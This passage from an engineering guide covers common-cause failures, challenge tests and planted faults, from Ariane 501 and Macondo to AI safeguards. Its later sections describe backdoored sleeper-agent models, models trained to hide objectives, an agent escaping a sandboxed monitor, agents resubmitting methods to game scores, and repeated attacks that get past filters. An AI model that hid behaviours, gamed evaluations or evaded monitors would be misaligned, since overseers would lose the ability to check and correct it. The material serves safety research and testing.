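The simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other safeguards. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

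βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and a tenth of failures from a shared cause, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. A modest amount of sharing has made the pair nearly eleven times worse than the 1 in 10,000 expected from independent safeguards. The table shows other values of β, and what happens if the team adds a third safeguard that the same causes can disable:

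| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 | 1 in 1,997 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With a beta factor of 10 percent, the third safeguard hardly helps. Better parts don't help much either if they only wear out less often. Suppose a manufacturer eliminates nine-tenths of the failures that affect one safeguard at a time. Each safeguard now fails on 0.19 percent of demands instead of 1 percent, but the pair still fails on about 1 in 1,000 because the shared cause remains. The beta factor has risen from 10 to 53 percent. An analyst who kept using 10 percent would calculate that the pair fails on only about 1 in 5,200 demands.

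For equipment with a long history, engineers can estimate β from records. If 6 of 80 recorded pump failures had causes that would also have disabled the pump's twin, β is 7.5 percent. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search US nuclear plants' failure reports for shared causes and enter them in a database. Analysts then group components that have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, since these are the most likely to fail together.

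New equipment has no such record, so engineers often use a checklist. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has one with 37 questions. Another, *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, asks whether the signal cables are separate at all positions, whether the channels use different technologies, and whether different people developed them without communicating. A formula turns the answers into a value of β. This value is a judgement expressed as a number, and it accounts only for the kinds of sharing that the checklist includes.

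### Ariane 501 and its identical backup

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the flight computer, which would switch to the other if the first failed.

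Both units stopped almost at the same moment. The backup stopped first, so the flight computer had nothing to switch to. Each unit had tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias to a format that was too small to hold it.

The engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. They knew that seven variables could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against the new rocket's trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification.

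The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the unit. The team had used this feature once, in 1989.

The rocket might have survived the software error if the specification hadn't also required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That rule makes sense when a component breaks at random, because the other unit is probably healthy. But both units ran the same program on the same flight, so they made the same error and shut down even though their hardware was working. A third identical unit would have shut down too. β was 100 percent for this fault, though it might have been a few percent for random hardware faults.

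The Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. The reasoning failed at the second step of the four-step argument given at the beginning, because a spare doesn't correct a mistake in the design.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but software models replaced the two real units in the full-flight simulations. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended turning off unneeded functions after lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct.

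### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A backup with different software might have saved Ariane 5. In N-version programming, separate people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on programmers making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

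Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

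Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Based on these individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision of the program's arithmetic. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so having the same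 teachers can't explain them.

One possible explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that nine-tenths of demands are easy and no program ever fails on them, while on the rest each program fails one time in ten. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all demands. Two programs fail together on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of demands, or 1 in 1,000, ten times as often as their individual failure rates would suggest. They share no code and their authors never met, but both have trouble with the same cases.

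### The defence of diverse software

The strongest criticism of the Knight and Leveson experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no required development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small. In UCLA's own study of six programs, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

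Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA experiment that used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson say that this experiment also found that failures weren't independent, and that one of their critics was on the research team.

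The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, they can't outvote the correct one, though there may be no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a rocket in flight, but other systems can stop safely. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. In such a system, two programs that fail in different ways may still prevent an accident.

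Voting also reduced failures in these experiments. For three programs chosen from Knight and Leveson's 27, it cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about eighteenfold. In the NASA experiment, it cut the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, or thirtyfold. But if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the voted rate would have been about 0.000001. The results are therefore stronger evidence against calculations that assume independence than against using different programs. They don't show whether spending the money on testing one program would have worked better. Students wrote all of the programs, so the rates may not apply to professional work.

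The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method, because writing many versions of a program takes little effort with language models. But versions from the same model could easily share a misunderstanding. Someone who wants to rely on them can count how often they fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson did.

### What redundancy can show a regulator

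The US Federal Aviation Administration requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can test for that directly, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that redundancy became so important partly because it seems to solve this problem. If tests show that a part fails with probability 0.0001, an engineer can put two in parallel, multiply their failure probabilities, and report a combined probability of 0.00000001 without another test.

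Engineers can justify multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities only if they have evidence that the parts fail independently. They could test both parts together and count joint failures, but these are so rare that the test would again take far too long. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

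Making the parts different helps, but Downer points out that engineers can vary only a limited number of features, and the parts still share an environment. Two engines with completely different designs can both fail if they meet birds much bigger than their designers expected. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash.

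A failure can also spread from one part to another. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots almost no control. Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how spares can even make this danger worse. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Its chance of being lost is then:

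- **With two engines:** (1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² = 0.028
- **With four engines:** (1 − 0.99⁴) + 0.09⁴ = 0.039

The part in brackets is the chance of at least one explosion, and the rest is the chance that all the engines fail without exploding. With four engines, a complete loss of power is very unlikely, but more engines could explode. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing made a similar argument for giving the 777 two engines.

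Physically separate parts can fail together if the same people maintain them. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff checked all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

Downer accepts redundancy as a way to build safer machines. Showing a regulator that an aircraft keeps flying after one engine stops provides useful evidence about that failure, but the calculated rate at which all the engines fail is much weaker evidence. Airliners are about as safe as regulators predict, but Downer attributes this mainly to long service records and to new models that closely resemble old ones. If he is right, aviation's good record doesn't validate multiplying failure probabilities. Industries with newer technology have shorter records, so they depend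 more on this calculation and have less evidence to support it.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safety techniques

AI developers increasingly describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask whether those layers would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures had a cause that disabled all ten, the chance would be about 1 in 100.

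They compare seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend. These are the first five:

- **Human feedback** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
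- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.

The table shows which of the seven conditions Dung and Mai think could defeat each technique:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
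| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems cooperate against people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

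Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have almost the same weaknesses, because all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these methods is very risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the last weakness.

The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer weaknesses but cost much more, so competing developers may not want to pay for them. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the results.

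The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They didn't measure how often any technique fails, and some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, their summary table marks iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could catch some of these failures.

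Counting shared weaknesses doesn't produce a beta factor either, because two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition but fail in different cases. Techniques with different weaknesses can also fail together if the conditions that make them fail tend to occur together. For example, debate could fail if the models cooperate against the judge, and representation engineering could fail if the models learned early to deceive. A model that deceives its developers may be more likely to cooperate with another model against them.

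For safeguards already in use, a team can measure joint failures. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 commands, and human testers caught 6 of those, so 110 got past both. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and about 100 would have got past both. The sample is small, but it suggests that commands that are hard for the classifier are also hard for people.

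### How to look for shared causes

The search starts with the coverage claim for a particular failure:

1. List the safeguards that the claim relies on, and write down everything each one needs to work.
2. Mark anything that appears on more than one list.
3. Suppose that each marked item is missing or wrong, and count the safeguards that still work.
4. Check whether the event that creates the need for the safeguards could also disable them, as the DC-10's exploding engine did.

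The lists should include people and beliefs as well as equipment:

| Shared item | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Did the same people, or people with similar training, design both? | Four programmers compare cosines instead of angles |
| Data | Did developers build or test both with the same examples? | Two filters miss a kind of command that was absent from their training data |
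| Models | Do both use the same AI model, or versions of it? | An agent and the model that monitors it misread a request in the same way |
| Infrastructure | Do both depend on one server, network or account? | An agent deletes files and their backups through one account |
| Power | Would one outage or blown fuse stop both? | An alarm and its backup share a supply |
| Maintenance | Does one person service or update both? | Staff leave the oil seals out of all three engines |
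| Assumptions | Would one false belief defeat both? | Both of Ariane 5's units assume a limit on the horizontal bias |

Suppose the safeguards for the agent that could delete a company's files are a classifier, a human reviewer and a nightly backup. The classifier and the reviewer may both receive only the command "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show which files the script will delete. If the agent's account can also write to the backup drive, the same script could erase the backup. The shared input and the shared account access would then be enough to defeat all three safeguards. Similarly, if every monitor runs inside the agent's sandbox, an escape like those in 2026 could leave the agent unmonitored.

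The team should first try to stop the safeguards from depending on the same thing. It could show the reviewer which files the script would delete, and store the backup where the agent's account can't reach it. If it can't separate two safeguards, it should include the shared cause in the calculation.

When there isn't enough data to estimate β, the team can work out how small it would have to be for its claim to hold. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1 demand in 100, and the team wants to claim that both fail on no more than 1 in 2,000. The claim is true only if β is below about 4 percent. If the team can't justify a β that low, it should make a weaker claim or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the shared items.

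## Test the safeguard under the conditions of the failure

In a challenge test, engineers cause the failure a safeguard was built to prevent, or a safe stand-in for it, and observe whether the safeguard stops it. The test can reveal faults that an analysis on paper can't, such as a loose wire or a blade that is too weak to cut.

### How to design a challenge test

In the boiler example, the relief valve should keep the pressure below 20 bar when the thermostat sticks and scale blocks the outlet. Testing this on the real boiler could burst it, so the engineers fit the valve to a test vessel that can hold 60 bar, lock the burner on and close the outlet. Blowing compressed air through the valve would be easier, but would show only that the valve opens at 12 bar. The coverage claim also requires the valve to release steam at least as fast as the boiler produces it.

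The test conditions should match the real ones, many of which the coverage claim already lists. For example, testing a valve that has spent a year in hard water is better than testing a new one. The engineers should record how any remaining difference could affect the result. If the test vessel has more room for steam than the boiler, for instance, the pressure rises more slowly and the valve has more time to act.

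Before the test, the engineers write down what counts as failure, here a pressure of 20 bar or more. If they wait until they see a reading of 20.5 bar, they may be tempted to blame the gauge or decide the shell could probably hold a little more.

They also run the test with the valve blocked, to confirm that the pressure would reach a dangerous level without it:

| Highest pressure, valve blocked | Highest pressure, valve working | Conclusion |
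|---|---|---|
| 35 bar | 14 bar | The valve prevented the failure |
| 35 bar | 24 bar | The valve didn't prevent the failure |
| 15 bar | 13 bar | The test was too weak to tell |

In the last row, the valve appears to pass, but the pressure would have stayed below 20 bar anyway.

The same design works for an AI agent that could delete a company's files. The developer copies the files into a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep software from reaching other systems, and gives the agent a task that could lead it to delete the wrong folder. With the approval step turned off, the agent should sometimes delete the folder. If it never tries, the test can't show whether the approval step would prevent the deletion. Anthropic avoided this problem in its study of permission prompts by inserting the dangerous command instead of relying on the agent to produce it.

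### Fault injection and planted faults

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault while a system is running and observe how the system responds. They might unplug a sensor, cut the power to one of two computers or send a false reading.

A test can miss side effects of a fault if testers introduce the fault too late in the chain of events. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS began with the movement of the stabilizer, so it left out the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would have set off in a realistic simulator. Injecting a fault near the start of the chain also produces side effects that the testers might not have thought to include.

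A planted fault is a known fault put into a system to test whether a check finds it or a remedy removes it. For example, GS Yuasa could have put debris in a few battery cells and sent them through its CT scanner with the others. The scanner would have missed the debris because its settings couldn't show it, and the company would have learned this before any battery caught fire.

Fault injection is usually better for safeguards that act while a system is running, such as valves, interlocks and backup computers, because it shows whether they respond in time. Planted faults are better for inspections, audits and repairs. If an inspector scans 100 ordinary batteries and finds nothing wrong, the batteries may all be good or the scanner may be poor. If ten of the batteries contain planted debris, a supervisor can count how many of those ten the scanner missed.

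### Macondo and the tests of shear rams

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig run by Transocean, and exploded. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*.

The last physical safeguard was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Some, the annular preventers and pipe rams, seal the space around the drill pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, is meant to cut through the pipe with two blades and then seal the whole well. If an explosion cut the rig's connections to the blowout preventer, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram.

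Years earlier, the US offshore regulator had asked WEST Engineering Services whether such rams could cut the pipe then used on rigs, under the most demanding conditions expected. The firm's *Mini Shear Study* (2002) covers 14 rigs. The operators of seven had chosen not to test their rams. Of the seven rams tested in a workshop, five cut the pipe and sealed.

The firm then added the extra pressure the rams would have to overcome at the rigs' maximum water depth. One ram that had passed in the workshop no longer had enough force. The firm excluded another because its files didn't contain that ram's cutting pressure, which left three successes out of six.

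The firm's follow-up, WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004), summarizes this result by saying that only three of fourteen rigs were found able to cut pipe at their maximum depth. That is accurate, but it is easy to misread as eleven failures. Three of those eleven rigs had rams with too little force, and nobody knew whether the other eight had enough.

Even the workshop tests were easier than the real task. The industry standard required large blowout preventers to cut 5-inch pipe weighing 19.5 pounds a foot, while some deepwater projects used 6⅝-inch pipe weighing more than twice as much. The tests were done with no tension on the pipe and no pressure in the well. Under the standard's suggested procedure, testers hung about four feet of pipe straight down through the ram and could loosely guide its lower part to limit bending.

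Tests were also expensive. Drilling Contractor (2013) puts the usual cost at $200,000 to $400,000 each, so manufacturers often relied on a formula:

force = 0.577 × yield strength × cross-sectional area

The yield strength is the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently. For steel with a yield strength of 135,000 pounds per square inch and a cross-section of 6.6 square inches, the formula gives about 514,000 pounds.

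WEST Engineering Services found that cutting the pipe sometimes took more force than the simple formula predicts. The blades bite a short way into the pipe and then pull it apart, so steel that stretches more before it breaks can be harder to cut, which the formula doesn't account for. The firm fitted a better formula to the manufacturers' data, but its predictions for this grade of steel were still typically off by about 77,000 pounds (the standard error). A ram that could exert 550,000 pounds would pass by the simple formula and might still fail to cut the pipe.

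By 2004, US rules required operators to submit information showing that their rams could cut the pipe in the hole at the highest expected surface pressure. The firm had concluded in a 2002 study that only a test could prove this. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had that conclusion on its website by September 2008.

### Why the ram didn't seal the well

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the fullest account of the blowout preventer's failure. At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed an annular preventer, which didn't seal, probably because the flow had worn away its rubber. Four minutes later, a pipe ram sealed the well. The first explosions came about two minutes after that, when oil and gas that had already passed the blowout preventer ignited.

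The investigators think the explosions triggered the deadman, which activated the blind shear ram. But the drill pipe had buckled and was off centre. Part of it lay outside the blades, so the ram squeezed that part instead of cutting it and couldn't close fully. The blades also punctured the pipe, which let oil escape again from a well the pipe ram had sealed minutes earlier.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, closing the pipe ram probably caused the buckling, because it left much higher pressure inside the drill pipe than outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and where a pipe curves, its wall is slightly longer on the outer side of the curve than on the inner side. The pressure inside the pipe therefore pushes on a slightly larger area on the outer side and bends the pipe further. If this is right, the pipe ram worked, but closing it buckled the pipe and so defeated the next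 safeguard.

Other investigators attributed the buckling to the flow of oil or to forces on the ends of the pipe. Some evidence is also consistent with the ram closing two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it. The Chemical Safety Board couldn't rule out every alternative. Whatever the cause of the buckling and the timing of the ram, the recovered pipe was off-centre, and later modelling indicated that the ram couldn't have cut it in that position.

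A ram could have passed the standard test without any of this coming to light:

| Condition | Minimum standard test | Macondo on 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 5-inch | 5½-inch |
| Position | Hanging straight down | Buckled and off-centre |
| Pressure | None in the well | High inside the pipe, much lower outside |
| Location | Workshop | Seabed |

The blind shear ram had been a doubtful choice even before the accident. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used 6⅝-inch pipe, which was beyond the ram's capacity according to the manufacturer's latest guidance. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram and then close the blind shear ram over the empty hole, but the deadman wasn't programmed to do this. The blind shear ram had cut pipe of that size once, in 2003, but one success couldn't show that it would do so reliably.

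The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also concluded that if the annular preventer had sealed that night, the blind shear ram probably couldn't have cut even a centred 5½-inch pipe, because it would have had to close against the pressure trapped in the well. A realistic test therefore has to include the conditions that other safeguards create when they work.

### The miswired valve

The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either should have been able to close the ram, but both had wiring faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires had probably drained a battery, so the pod did not work on the day of the accident.

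In the yellow pod, the fault was in the valve that started the ram. The valve had two wire coils, and the magnetic field from either one was enough to open it. Someone had connected the wires so that the two fields cancelled out:

| Coils with power | Correctly wired valve | Miswired valve |
|---|---|---|
| First only | Opens | Opens |
| Second only | Opens | Opens |
| Both | Opens | Stays closed |

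The deadman powered both coils at once, so this valve should have stayed closed. The investigators think it opened, and the system worked, only because another battery had run down and left one coil without power.

Testing each coil separately would have missed the fault. Both the manufacturer's procedure and Transocean's included a test with both coils on, but investigators found no record that anyone had done it on this valve. The rig's weekly tests didn't reveal the fault either, because they closed the ram at low pressure through a different valve. No US regulation required a test of the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that the first sign of a fault in such a system would be its failure in an emergency.

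The test equipment also misled investigators after the accident. The switch settings for powering one coil and for powering both were the reverse of what they thought. Later tests uncovered the mistake, and the investigators had to reinterpret the earlier results. They could have found it sooner by first checking the equipment on a valve with known wiring.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used fault injection to check its explanation. Its testers miswired a spare valve the same way. The valve stayed closed when they powered both coils, but opened when they cut the power to one, as a dying battery would.

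After the accident, US regulations began to require tests of the deadman, but the Board warned that these tests could still miss such faults. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to close the ram. If testers check only whether the ram closes, the system can pass with three computers broken. To find the miswired valve, testers would have to disable the blue pod and run the yellow pod with both of its computers and fresh batteries.

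Manufacturers have since tested rams in harder conditions. SLB's *Testing Verifies BroadShear Rams' Shearing Ability of Hardbanded Tool Joints*, a manufacturer's account, describes tests of a newer ram on off-centre 6⅝-inch pipe, with the regulator's representatives present. But WGK's *Evaluate Oil and Gas Industry's Ability to Perform BOP Shearing Tests* (2015) reports that, five years after the accident, the industry hadn't tested how flowing oil and gas affect pipe cutting.

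### Planted faults in AI models

An AI model can also have a fault that ordinary tests don't reveal. For example, it might behave well until it sees a particular phrase, or favour one country's interests only when certain topics come up. Researchers usually don't know whether a model has such a fault, so they can't tell whether an audit that finds nothing has missed something. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for planting faults in models. Researchers often call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

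The best-known early experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the input and normally otherwise, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly.

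The harmful behaviour could survive all of these methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations while the behaviour remained. The researchers could detect this because they knew the trigger, and they might otherwise have concluded that the training had worked.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a planted fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, studied the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data.

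Several teams found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data. The one team without access to the data failed. This suggests that a company's own auditors might find a fault that outside auditors with less access would miss, though one failure can't show that the task is impossible without the data.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

Testing an audit on one planted fault reveals little about how well it would find others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

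At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. The researchers then tested each model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. This is like running the boiler test with the valve blocked, because an audit can find a fault only if the model has one.

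An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could list ten possible behaviours after each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right, so an auditor who had to give only one answer would probably do worse.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
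| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it could overlook useful evidence, mistake it for noise or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. Testing the tool alone would miss this problem, just as testing one coil missed the wiring fault.

The best tool also worked much better on models trained with documents than on models trained with conversations. On the document-trained models, it succeeded 86.6 or 82.6 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had trained them to hide the behaviour. Its overall average was 58 percent, so it must have succeeded only about 31 percent of the time on the conversation-trained models. Someone who had planted faults only with documents would have thought the tool worked very well.

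### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The main objection to testing with planted faults is that real ones may be easier or harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs. Training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity, and researchers can read signs of the subject in that change. A fault that developed gradually during a model's main training might leave no such trace, so an auditing tool could do well on planted faults by detecting that someone had planted them.

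*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research in which results from model organisms depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The paper proposes checking that a model's internal activity and written reasoning look natural before using it in experiments.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a developer claims that safety training always removes harmful behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* is a counterexample, even if no natural fault works the same way. But it doesn't show how often safety training fails on natural faults, which could be easier to remove than behaviour that researchers tied to a hidden trigger. The objection matters much more for a claim that an audit finds 58 percent of hidden faults, because that figure depends on which faults the researchers planted and how.

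Researchers can reduce the problem by planting the same fault in several ways and reporting each result separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They can also test a remedy on faults that models already have.

### Ten failures that models already had

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took the second approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could develop training methods to reduce ten known failures in existing models, none of them planted for the study. The failures included deception, invented facts, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

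For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark closes 0.3 / 0.4 = 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closed 75, 75 and 1 percent of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 18 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, so an agent couldn't succeed by making the model useless.

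The agents never saw the questions on these benchmarks, and they didn't know that the researchers had held back another benchmark for each failure. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the held-back benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then chose a method for each failure and tested it in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, where it helped in almost every case. The improvements also carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

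Some of these reductions are modest. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also point out that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. Unlike the humans, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

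In a further experiment, an agent reduced all ten failures at once in an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its method, so this score is weaker evidence than the results on benchmarks the agent hadn't seen.

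Using a fixed test to guide development can make its results misleading. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The researchers also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of them because an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods was among those reported as the best.

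### Opponents who adapt

Unlike steam in a boiler, someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime can look for the weakest part of its safeguards, and may try hundreds of ways around them. The attacks in a test set fixed in advance don't change in response to the defence, so the results make the defence look stronger than it is.

Suppose that a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks. Its developer might say that it stops 99 percent of attacks, but that describes an opponent who picks one attack from the list at random and gives up if it fails. If an opponent keeps trying, and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

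1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a filter blocks 99 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent after 100 attempts and more than 99 percent after 500. An opponent who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. Once an attack works, the opponent can reuse or share it, and the filter may then block almost none of that opponent's attempts.

A list of known attacks is also a weak test if the attacks predate the filter, because none of them was designed to get past it. The developer may have used the same attacks, or similar ones, to build the filter. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to particular AI defences and got past most of the defences they tested, including many that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

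A better test lets skilled people study the defence, see the result of each attempt and change their approach. The developer should report how much time and knowledge the testers needed to succeed, because a percentage alone doesn't show how long the defence would last. A fixed test set is still useful for checking whether an update has made the filter worse at stopping attacks it used to block.

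In its principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan to reassess them after release. The filter's developer could decide beforehand that the filter fails if a team of five specialists who know how it works can get one complete set of dangerous instructions from the model within 200 hours. The developer should also give the team the same task with the filter turned off. If the team can't get the instructions even then, its failure with the filter on isn't evidence that the filter works.

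## Work out how much a passed test shows

A relief valve that opens in all 300 tests may still fail the next time it is needed. How much those passes show depends on how likely a bad valve would be to pass every test, and engineers can often estimate that probability.

### The limit after a run without failures

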